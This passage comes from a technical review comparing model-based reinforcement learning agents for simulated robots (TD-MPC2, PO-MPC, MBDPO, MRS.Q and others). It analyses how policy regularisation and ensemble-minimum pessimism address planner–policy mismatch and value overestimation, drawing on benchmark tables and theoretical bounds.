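Overestimating an action's value still increases its weight, but only recorded actions can receive weight. The imitation term therefore cannot promote an action missing from the data, although the Q-maximising term in the loss still can. The weights also differ from the exact regularised solution because BOOM normalises them across samples from many states instead of separately in each state. A mediocre action in a high-value state can therefore outweigh the best action in a low-value state.

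Serra-Gomez and colleagues list a related method, TDMPBC, that weights recorded actions by the return that followed them, so value errors cannot distort the weights. But returns from full episodes vary a lot, and early in training the buffer may contain few good episodes to imitate.

BOOM's published scores are higher than those that Serra-Gomez and colleagues obtained for TD-MPC2 on six of the seven HumanoidBench tasks for which they list both. On the humanoid run task, for example, BOOM scored 330 and TD-MPC2 149. On the Control Suite, BOOM scored lower than TD-MPC2 on six of seven tasks. The two sets of scores come from different code and use different kinds of average, so the small differences on the Control Suite may not reflect a real difference in performance.

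### Between pure value and pure imitation

Serra-Gomez and colleagues propose PO-MPC, a method that ranges from TD-MPC2 at β = 0 to imitation as β approaches infinity.

- The agent trains two Q functions. The planner uses an ordinary one, while the policy learns from another that subtracts penalties for future departures from the reference. The penalties therefore do not distort the planner's scores.
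- A separate network learns to summarise the stored plans and serves as the reference policy.
- The policy loss divides the Q term and the KL term by running measures of their spread. At β = 1 they have about equal weight, while β = 0.1 gives the KL term roughly 10% of the weight and β = 9 gives it 90%.

Serra-Gomez and colleagues trained each agent five times per task for a million steps. The table gives the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, for both benchmarks and for a selection of HumanoidBench tasks.

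| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, 7 tasks | 886 | 936 | 940 | 939 | 938 |
| HumanoidBench, 13 tasks | 255 | 590 | 532 | 723 | 744 |
| Run | 149 | 828 | 899 | 907 | 884 |
| Walk | 634 | 932 | 834 | 931 | 934 |
| Slide | 174 | 314 | 451 | 733 | 620 |
| Pole | 142 | 775 | 338 | 960 | 908 |
| Stair | 58 | 81 | 108 | 326 | 339 |
| Balance, simple version | 66 | 87 | 69 | 363 | 690 |
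| Maze | 275 | 350 | 234 | 347 | 354 |

On HumanoidBench, even the weakest penalty doubled TD-MPC2's overall score, and the two stronger ones nearly tripled it. On the Control Suite, all the regularised agents scored within four points of one another.

Intermediate strengths of regularisation beat pure imitation overall, but the advantage comes from a minority of tasks. At β = 1, PO-MPC's 95% confidence interval is entirely above BMPC's on five of the 13 HumanoidBench tasks (run, slide, stair and the two versions of balancing). On the harder version of balancing, PO-MPC scored only 68 against BMPC's 58. On walking, standing and the maze, the two agents scored within three points of each other.

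Regularisation strength probably matters more than Lin and colleagues' ablation suggested. They compared strengths on dog trot and humanoid run, two tasks where all of PO-MPC's settings score about the same. On the pole task, raising β from 0.1 to 1 nearly tripled the score.

The overall HumanoidBench scores rise with β and then fall for pure imitation, as expected from a trade-off between value errors and lost improvement. The fall is less certain than the rise because the pure-imitation score comes from BMPC, which learns V from simulated steps, whereas PO-MPC learns Q from recorded ones. Serra-Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the end of their scale corresponds to a variant of BMPC that learns Q, not the version in the table. Some of the drop from 744 to 590 could therefore come from the different value targets. Training PO-MPC with the Q term removed from its policy loss would separate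 the effect of these targets from that of pure imitation.

Serra-Gomez and colleagues attribute the weaker results of pure imitation to a policy that settles too early on one behaviour and explores too little, and the weaker results at low β to policy mismatch. They reported returns but did not measure value errors, so the trial does not establish that overestimation caused the losses at low β.

PO-MPC at β = 1 also scored higher than BOOM's published results on all 14 tasks where Serra-Gomez and colleagues list both. The largest gap was on the humanoid run task, where PO-MPC scored 907 and BOOM scored 330. BOOM's scores came from its code repository and were averaged over three runs, so this is not a matched comparison either.

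### Constraining the search instead

LOOP, whose loss bound appeared earlier, instead reduces the mismatch by keeping the planner close to the learned policy, according to Lin and colleagues. This is attractive in theory because the planner is the policy that acts. If the planner maximises its estimated score minus a KL penalty, the single-decision cap can apply to the agent's actual behaviour, with the learned policy as the reference. Adding 194ε for an unconstrained planner is then unnecessary. But a planner kept close to a poor policy can improve on it only a little at a time.

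Lin and colleagues argued that constraining the search inevitably harms exploration and data efficiency, and cited LOOP's lower performance than the original TD-MPC. This comparison is weak evidence because the two agents also learn different kinds of world model.

The 2026 diffusion method, MBDPO, builds the penalty into the search. It starts with a random action sequence and refines it in several steps. At each step, the world model simulates many variations on the sequence, and the method moves the sequence towards those with high scores. The score combines predicted rewards with a final Q estimate, as in TD-MPC2, and subtracts η times a learned "energy" that should be low for actions common in the data. During training, a network learns to reproduce the refinement steps, so the agent can later generate a plan without simulating candidates.

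#### Two bounds on the gap

*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* motivates the penalty with two bounds. Let π be the search policy, μ the policy that produced the data, and D the largest KL divergence of π from μ at any state. The first bound compares the value targets that the two policies would produce from the same estimate Q̂:

largest difference in targets ≤ γ × (largest |Q̂|) × √(2D)

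With estimates between 0 and 100 and γ = 0.99, the targets can differ by at most 99 points, so the bound is vacuous once D exceeds 0.5. The bound also does not measure value error, because a better policy should produce different targets even if Q̂ were exact.

The second bound is a lower limit on real improvement:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ (estimated improvement)/(1 − γ) − C₁D − C₂ × (largest error in Q̂)

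Here J is the true return, and the estimated improvement is the difference in average Q̂ between the two policies' actions, in states that μ visits. C₁ and C₂ depend on the discount factor and the range of values. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) gives the classic result of this type, in which the constant on D is 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest advantage of any action over the current policy. With A = 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 39,600, so a divergence of only 0.001 subtracts about 40 points. The bound is a reason to stay near the data, but a search policy that breaks the condition may still improve.

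#### What the penalty contributes

MBDPO matched or beat TD-MPC2 and three other established agents on average across 121 tasks, with at least three runs each. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up 74 different objects. MBDPO succeeded more than 75% of the time, while the other agents failed to learn within 4 million steps. MBDPO's search also stayed closer to the policy network than TD-MPC2's did on the eight tasks where the researchers measured this. MBDPO took about as long to train as TD-MPC2, but it needed roughly 90 seconds to run ten episodes of a typical Control Suite task, compared with 49 seconds for TD-MPC2.

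An ablation on a fixed dataset covering 80 tasks suggests that the penalty was not the main cause of the gains. Without any penalty, MBDPO scored 75.3 and TD-MPC2 57.1, so 18 points of MBDPO's lead came from other parts of the method. A moderate penalty helped, according to the paper. Performance was stable for η between 0.3 and 1, but fell below 70 at η = 5, where imitation dominated.

The energy may also fail to represent the intended reference policy. The network learns the energy by distinguishing the action recorded in a state from actions recorded in other states, which estimates how much more common an action is in that state than in the data as a whole. Suppose action A makes up 50% of the actions both in this state and overall, while action B makes up 5% here and 1% overall. The energy then favours B, whose ratio is 5 compared with 1 for A, although A is ten times as common in this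 state. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that actions from other states are spread almost evenly over all possible actions. A large and diverse dataset may come close to this but does not guarantee it.

### Where the algorithms depart from the theorems

The 2025 preprint of TD-M(PC)² proves no guarantee for the regularised algorithm. Its theorems concern planning with wrong values and how policy mismatch grows without the penalty. The abstract of the 2026 proceedings version, by Lin and colleagues, describes a "soft-constrained policy update" and a theoretical analysis of overestimation, but claims no guarantee for the update. Serra-Gomez and colleagues state that the method gives up guaranteed improvement for simplicity, because it trains the policy on an ordinary Q function without penalties for future departures.

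#### A penalty without a limit

A penalty with a constant weight does not keep KL(π ‖ μ) below any fixed limit. With Lin and colleagues' published settings, the divergence can be very large even when the policy copies the planner well. The loss gives randomness a weight of only 0.0001, while the term β log μ favours actions near the planner's mean. Leaving Q aside, the loss is smallest when the policy has the same mean as the planner and 1% of its standard deviation. For each action component, the KL divergence is then

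ln 100 − 1/2 ≈ 4.1

which adds up to about 250 for a humanoid with 61 components. Any bound that requires a small KL divergence is vacuous at that distance. The single-decision cap fares no better, because the difference in entropy adds at least 61 × ln 100, or about 281 points, when β is 1.

A nearly deterministic policy that copies the planner's average action may still be excellent. These figures show only that a small KL divergence cannot explain TD-M(PC)²'s success in trials.

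#### An average of old planners

The reference policy's log-probability is also hard to compute, because the buffer holds plans from many versions of the planner and the true data policy is a mixture of them. Lin and colleagues instead use the average of the individual log-probabilities, which is never higher than the mixture's log-probability. This substitution can change which action the penalty favours.

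Suppose an old planner steered left (−0.5) in some state and a newer one steers right (+0.5), perhaps to get round an obstacle. Each planner's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each supplies half of the data. The table gives the two versions of log μ for steering right and for going straight.

| Action | Log of the mixture | Average of the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Right (+0.5) | 0.7 | −23.6 |
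| Straight ahead (0) | −11.1 | −11.1 |

The mixture strongly favours steering right or left. The average of the logs favours going straight ahead, which neither planner would do. In effect, the loss pulls the policy towards the geometric mean of the old planners. When α equals β, the single-decision cap still holds relative to this new reference policy, but that policy might drive into the obstacle, in which case the cap would be of little use.

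PO-MPC's learned reference does not remove the problem, because Serra-Gomez and colleagues show that in its default form it converges to the same average of logs. In three-run trials on HumanoidBench, the learned reference performed as well as the stored plans on average and better on some tasks, which they attribute to less noise in the policy updates. By their formula, this form of training settles on a compromise between the planner's old behaviours, weighted towards the more confident planners, and not on one of those behaviours as they expected. BMPC's refreshed plans help more directly, because they replace old behaviours that the current planner would no longer choose.

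The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(π ‖ μ), which the cap uses, penalises the policy for taking actions that the planner avoids, while KL(μ ‖ π) penalises it for missing actions that the planner takes. Wang and colleagues' paper gives KL(μ ‖ π) for BMPC, but Serra-Gomez and colleagues found that the published code uses KL(π ‖ μ). They also tried both directions when training PO-MPC's reference. The second direction helped at low β on the stair task, where exploration matters, but hurt performance on simple balancing, which requires precision.

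#### Values that keep changing

TD-M(PC)² estimates the value of its new policy. The version of the cap for such an agent requires the policy to be the exact maximiser for the current estimate. In practice, the network takes one small step towards the maximiser at each update, while the estimate and the reference keep changing.

PO-MPC comes closer to meeting the assumptions of its own convergence theorem but does not fully meet them, because the robots have continuous actions and the values are estimates. The proof also assumes a fixed reference policy, whereas PO-MPC's reference follows a planner that changes throughout training, so a policy that improves relative to an earlier reference may not improve relative to the current one.

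The scaling in PO-MPC's losses creates a further mismatch. The theorem uses the same β in the policy update and in the penalties subtracted from the value target. In the algorithm, the policy loss divides Q by its spread, but the value target does not rescale rewards or values. If Q has a spread of 50, the policy update penalises a departure 50 times as heavily, relative to value, as the target does. The policy and the value function are then trained for different objectives, and the difference changes with the spread of Q as the agent learns.

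## Constraining the policy compared with lowering the value estimates

The regularised agents keep the learned policy close to the planner. Chang and colleagues instead recommend leaving the policy unconstrained and lowering the value estimates. Their agent, MRS.Q, scored higher than three regularised agents on three of four benchmarks. But it also differs from them in its model, value learning and training settings, so those scores alone do not establish that lowering the value estimates is the better remedy.

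### The lowest of ten estimates

MRS.Q adds TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, a combination that overestimated values and lost return on most tasks. To counter this, it trains ten value functions instead of MR.Q's two and uses the target

y = r + γ × (lowest of the ten estimates of Q(s′, p(s′)))

where p is the learned policy. The planner also uses the lowest of the ten estimates for the final state of each candidate plan. TD-MPC2, by contrast, plans with a mean.

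Suppose one plan has predicted rewards of 3 and another of 1, and both end in states truly worth 50. All ten functions estimate 50 for the first end state. For the second, their estimates range from 40 to 70, with a mean of 55. Planning with the mean gives the plans scores of 51.5 and 54.4, so the agent chooses the second, which is worse. With the lowest estimate, the second plan's score falls to 39.8 and the agent chooses the first plan.

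MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in that it adds no random noise to its actions, normalises latent states as TD-MPC2 does, and gives more weight to predicting when episodes end. Chang and colleagues found that MRS.Q overestimated values much less than MR.Q with a planner did. Running the planner and ten value functions takes far more computation than running MR.Q alone, but about as much as running TD-MPC2.

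### Whether the planner is too unstable to imitate

Chang and colleagues object to policy penalties because the planner's choices change quickly during training. They scaled all actions to between −1 and 1 and calculated the mean squared difference between actions selected at intervals of 1,000 time steps. The planner's actions changed substantially more than the learned policy's in a wide range of environments. They argue that tying the policy to the planner's changing choices risks unstable or noisy learning.

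Part of this change may be random. The planner randomly samples both its candidates and its final action sequence, so two searches from the same state can give different actions even if nothing has been learned in between. Two independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the planner's minimum, have a mean squared difference of 0.005. A policy can average out such noise over many updates, and TD-M(PC)² reduces it further by storing the planner's whole distribution instead of one draw. The measurement does not separate this noise from changes caused by learning.

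The researchers also did not test whether the changes harm a regularised agent, as none of their ablations adds a policy penalty to MRS.Q. They treat the variation in the planner's actions as useful, and removed the exploration noise because, in their view, this variation already provides exploration.

### Scores after a million steps

Chang and colleagues trained every agent ten times per task for a million steps, using the default settings from each method's developers. For Gym tasks, they subtracted the score of random behaviour from both the agent's score and the score of TD3, an established agent without a planner, then divided the agent's result by TD3's. They divided the other scores by 1,000. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

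| Agent | Humanoid with hands | Humanoid without hands | DM Control, 28 tasks | Gym, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRS.Q | 0.58 (0.57–0.58) | 0.59 (0.58–0.60) | 0.81 (0.79–0.82) | 1.54 (1.46–1.60) |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.44 (0.41–0.46) | 0.51 (0.48–0.53) | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) | 0.62 (0.50–0.74) |
| BMPC | 0.38 (0.35–0.40) | 0.40 (0.37–0.43) | 0.86 (0.86–0.87) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| BOOM | 0.23 (0.20–0.26) | 0.55 (0.53–0.57) | 0.83 (0.83–0.84) | 0.61 (0.47–0.74) |
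| TD-MPC2 | 0.22 (0.19–0.25) | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 0.78 (0.77–0.80) | 0.38 (0.26–0.51) |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.38 (0.37–0.39) | 0.46 (0.45–0.48) | 0.65 (0.63–0.68) | 0.67 (0.55–0.88) |
| MR.Q, no planner | 0.31 (0.29–0.32) | 0.48 (0.46–0.49) | 0.84 (0.83–0.84) | 1.46 (1.41–1.52) |

MRS.Q clearly outscores every other agent only on the humanoid with hands. Its interval overlaps with MR.Q's on Gym and with TD-MPC2's on the humanoid without hands. The Gym result is also weak evidence about regularisation, because MR.Q without a planner already scores more than twice as high as any regularised agent. On DM Control, MRS.Q scores below both BMPC and MR.Q.

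Chang and colleagues infer that imitating the planner is not enough to fix the mismatch. BMPC's results are mixed evidence for this. Its network learns only by imitation, so an unstable planner should harm BMPC more than the other methods. It scores lowest in the table for the humanoid without hands but highest on DM Control.

#### An average over nine tasks

MRS.Q's lead over TD-M(PC)² on the humanoid with hands is smaller than it looks. Each average should cover 13 tasks, but TD-M(PC)²'s average of 0.44 matches the mean of only nine of its listed scores. Its scores on the other four tasks (crawling, the maze, standing and the simpler sitting task) are identical to TD-MPC2's, which suggests a reporting error. MRS.Q averages 0.76 on those four tasks, which raises its overall average. On the other nine, MRS.Q averages 0.49 and TD-M(PC)² averages 0.44.

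BOOM's average likewise fits its listed scores only if crawling is left out. Without that task, MRS.Q would still lead by 0.55 to 0.23.

#### Disagreement between trials

Other researchers have obtained very different scores for the same methods. On the humanoid run task, BMPC scored 109 in this comparison but 828 in the trial by Serra-Gomez and colleagues, both after a million steps. Their own method, PO-MPC, which this comparison did not include, had an interquartile mean of 723 on HumanoidBench at β = 1 in their trial, while MRS.Q's was 619 here. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because TD-MPC2 also scored higher in their trial, at 255 against 144. But MRS.Q's lead over three regularised agents does not show that it would outscore all of them.

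### What the ensemble contributes

Each ablation removes one part of MRS.Q and uses five training runs per task. The table shows the change in average score, calculated from the published averages.

| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DM Control | Without hands | With hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
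| Lower of two drawn from ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Mean of ten in planning | −0.72 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

For the last row, the paper's summary gives −0.33 on Gym and −0.02 on DM Control, which do not match its scores for individual tasks. The published intervals for these changes leave out the uncertainty in MRS.Q's own score, so they are too narrow. The large losses on Gym and on the humanoid with hands are well outside any reasonable margin of error.

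The last row is the most informative for a planning agent. Here the value targets still use the lowest of ten estimates, and only the planner's scores change. The return on Gym's humanoid task fell from 10,526 to 2,730, so lowering the estimates during training was not enough on these tasks. The agent also needed caution when choosing actions. A penalty on the learned policy affects the planner's scores only indirectly.

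Other design choices also affect scores. Replacing the normalisation of latent states with MR.Q's original activation function raised the humanoid scores by 0.06 without hands and 0.10 with them. MRS.Q with only two value functions scores 0.18 on the humanoid with hands, less than half the score of MR.Q with a planner, which also uses two. MR.Q with a planner repeats each action for two time steps while MRS.Q does not, so how much using only two functions lowers the score may depend on such settings.

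### Both remedies on TD-MPC2

It is fairer to compare the two approaches on the same agent, TD-MPC2. Chang and colleagues also modified TD-MPC2 to use the minimum of ten value functions, and TD-M(PC)² adds a policy penalty to it. The scores use the same scales as before. TD-MPC2's averages agree in both sets of results except on Gym, where they are 0.41 and 0.38. The table uses 0.41, which matches the individual task scores listed with the trial of ten value functions.

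| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | With ten-function minimum | With policy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 0.41 (0.27–0.57) | 0.48 (0.33–0.62) | 0.62 (0.50–0.74) |
| DM Control | 0.78 (0.77–0.80) | 0.81 (0.80–0.83) | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 0.60 (0.58–0.61) | 0.51 (0.48–0.53) |
| Humanoid with hands, as published | 0.22 (0.19–0.25) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) | 0.44 (0.41–0.46) |
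| Humanoid with hands, same nine tasks | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The ten-function minimum raised the scores on the four benchmarks by 0.07, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.11. The intervals overlap on all but DM Control, where they barely separate, and the humanoid with hands. The Gym gain comes entirely from Ant, whose return rose from 1,938 to 4,412, while returns on the other four tasks changed little or fell.

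The policy penalty changes the scores by +0.21, −0.02, −0.07 and +0.22. On the nine matching humanoid tasks with hands, its gain is 0.30, compared with 0.08 for the minimum. This supports Lin and colleagues' finding that their penalty more than doubled TD-MPC2's return on this robot, although they trained for 2 million steps. The intervals for the two remedies do not overlap on the run, pole, slide and walk tasks.

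The penalty also did harm that they could not have detected in their trials. On DM Control, they tested only dogs and humanoids. In the new runs, the penalty raised TD-MPC2's average on those seven tasks from 497 to 563, though the ten-function minimum raised it to 613. But the penalty lowered the return from 940 to 534 on a four-legged running task and from 737 to 358 on a swimming task. On the humanoid run task, it lowered the return from 791 to 444 for the humanoid without hands but raised it from 65 to 542 for the one with hands.

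On TD-MPC2, the penalty works better where the original agent fails badly, and the minimum is safer elsewhere. Neither result explains MRS.Q's high scores. TD-MPC2 with ten value functions scores 0.33 on the humanoid with hands, far below MRS.Q's 0.58, so much of the difference must come from MR.Q or from how its parts interact with pessimism. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is specific to MR.Q and might not work elsewhere without changes.

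### When low estimates hold an agent back

Lin and colleagues advised against pessimism where exploration is important. They were referring to conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. They thought it tends to lower all the estimates, so the planner avoids new actions and learns nothing about them. This was an intuition that they did not test. Conservative Q-learning differs from the ensemble minimum, but the risk could apply to both.

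The ablation scores for individual tasks are consistent with this warning. The table shows the return for each number of value functions, and the last column shows the return when the planner uses the mean of ten value functions.

| Task | 2 | 5 | 10 (MRS.Q) | 20 | 10, mean in planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 829 | 605 | 577 | 424 | 832 |
| Acrobot swing-up | 604 | 516 | 468 | 304 | 644 |
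| Hopper hop | 379 | 362 | 267 | 149 | 405 |
| Humanoid stand | 464 | 814 | 915 | 915 | 733 |
| Humanoid run, with hands | 30 | 243 | 783 | 823 | 142 |

In the first three tasks, the return fell each time the ensemble was enlarged, and planning with the mean restored it. With 20 functions, the interval for the pendulum runs from 0 to 849, which suggests that some runs never learned to swing it up. The humanoid tasks show the opposite pattern. The trend needs confirmation because these are only selected tasks and most of the scores come from five runs. It also does not prove that poor exploration was the cause, because low estimates can also put plans in the wrong order.

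Adding random noise to MRS.Q's actions lowered the average score by 0.13 on Gym and by 0.02 on each of the other benchmarks. But small random deviations at each step seldom produce a new kind of movement, such as the sustained swinging that gets a pendulum upright, so an agent with noisy actions could still never try a movement whose value it underestimates.

### What the minimum guarantees

Chang and colleagues prove nothing about the ensemble minimum. They cite earlier work by An and colleagues, who took the minimum of up to hundreds of value functions in offline learning. A simple calculation shows what the minimum can do. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lowest is below the true value on average by

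- 0.56σ with 2 functions
- 1.16σ with 5
- 1.54σ with 10
- 1.87σ with 20

The gain from each doubling shrinks, much as the benefit levelled off at about ten functions in the ablations.

MRS.Q's errors are unlikely to be independent. Its ten functions share an encoder and learn from the same targets and data, so they can all make the same mistake. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the lowest of the ten estimates is on average only 0.49σ below their mean. In the example where action A is worth 20 and action B is worth 5, suppose the estimates for B average 30. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest is about 14.6 on average, so A looks better. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest is about 26.9 on average, and the agent still prefers B.

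A guarantee does follow if the lowest estimate never exceeds the learned policy's true value. Let u be the largest gap between the two at any state, and assume the model and search are exact. The planner could copy the learned policy for three steps, and that plan would score at most γ³u below the policy's true return. The chosen plan scores at least as high, and its true value is no lower than its score, so it loses at most γ³u, or 0.97u at γ = 0.99. If the planner replans at every step, its total loss against the learned policy is at most γ²u/(1 − γ), or 98u. This coefficient is about half that of the earlier limit, 194ε.

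Overestimates no longer appear in this bound, but training doesn't ensure that the lowest estimate is below the true value everywhere. A larger ensemble makes the lowest estimate more likely to be below the true value, but it also increases u. The same trade-off limits any pessimistic method, including those with proofs for offline learning.

### Combining a penalty with pessimism

The methods already overlap. TD-M(PC)² combines a policy penalty with mild pessimism, because it inherits TD-MPC2's use of the lower of two value estimates in each target. MRS.Q may also have some built-in regularisation. The paper writes the target for one step, as above, but MRS.Q's settings specify three-step returns, which add up three recorded rewards before using a value estimate. The planner chose the recorded actions, so without a correction the value function learns the value of a mixed policy that takes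 two of every three later actions from the recorded behaviour.

Kim and Oh (2026) use this effect deliberately in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CPQL, averages targets of every length, giving weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ to the target with n recorded rewards. With a fixed dataset, the estimates converge to the value of a policy that follows the recorded behaviour with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. If the data always contain A, the learned policy always proposes B, and λ = 0.7, the estimated value of the state is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23, instead of 30.

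CPQL also lowers the estimates as conservative Q-learning does. Its loss penalises high values for the learned policy's actions and rewards high values for recorded ones. For a single state, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α[π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1]

where α is the strength of the pessimism. If the policy always takes an action that makes up 5% of the data, its estimate falls by 19α, while an action that the policy never takes gains α. The size of the reduction therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, which makes this form of pessimism resemble a policy penalty.

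Kim and Oh report that CPQL outperformed offline methods with one-step targets on D4RL and worked over a wide range of α, whereas conservative Q-learning is sensitive to it. They also prove that the mixed policy performs at least as well as the recorded behaviour. This suggests that some regularisation allows milder pessimism. But CPQL has no planner and learns from a fixed dataset, and its guarantee does not cover a planner whose new data keep changing the reference policy.

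In a planning agent, the penalty and the minimum could complement each other. The penalty makes the learned policy propose fewer unfamiliar actions, and the minimum lowers inflated estimates at the end of candidate plans, which the penalty does not constrain. Together they could also make the agent too cautious, especially on tasks like the pendulum. One could test this without changing the base algorithm by training TD-M(PC)² with ten value functions and using their minimum in both the targets and the planner.
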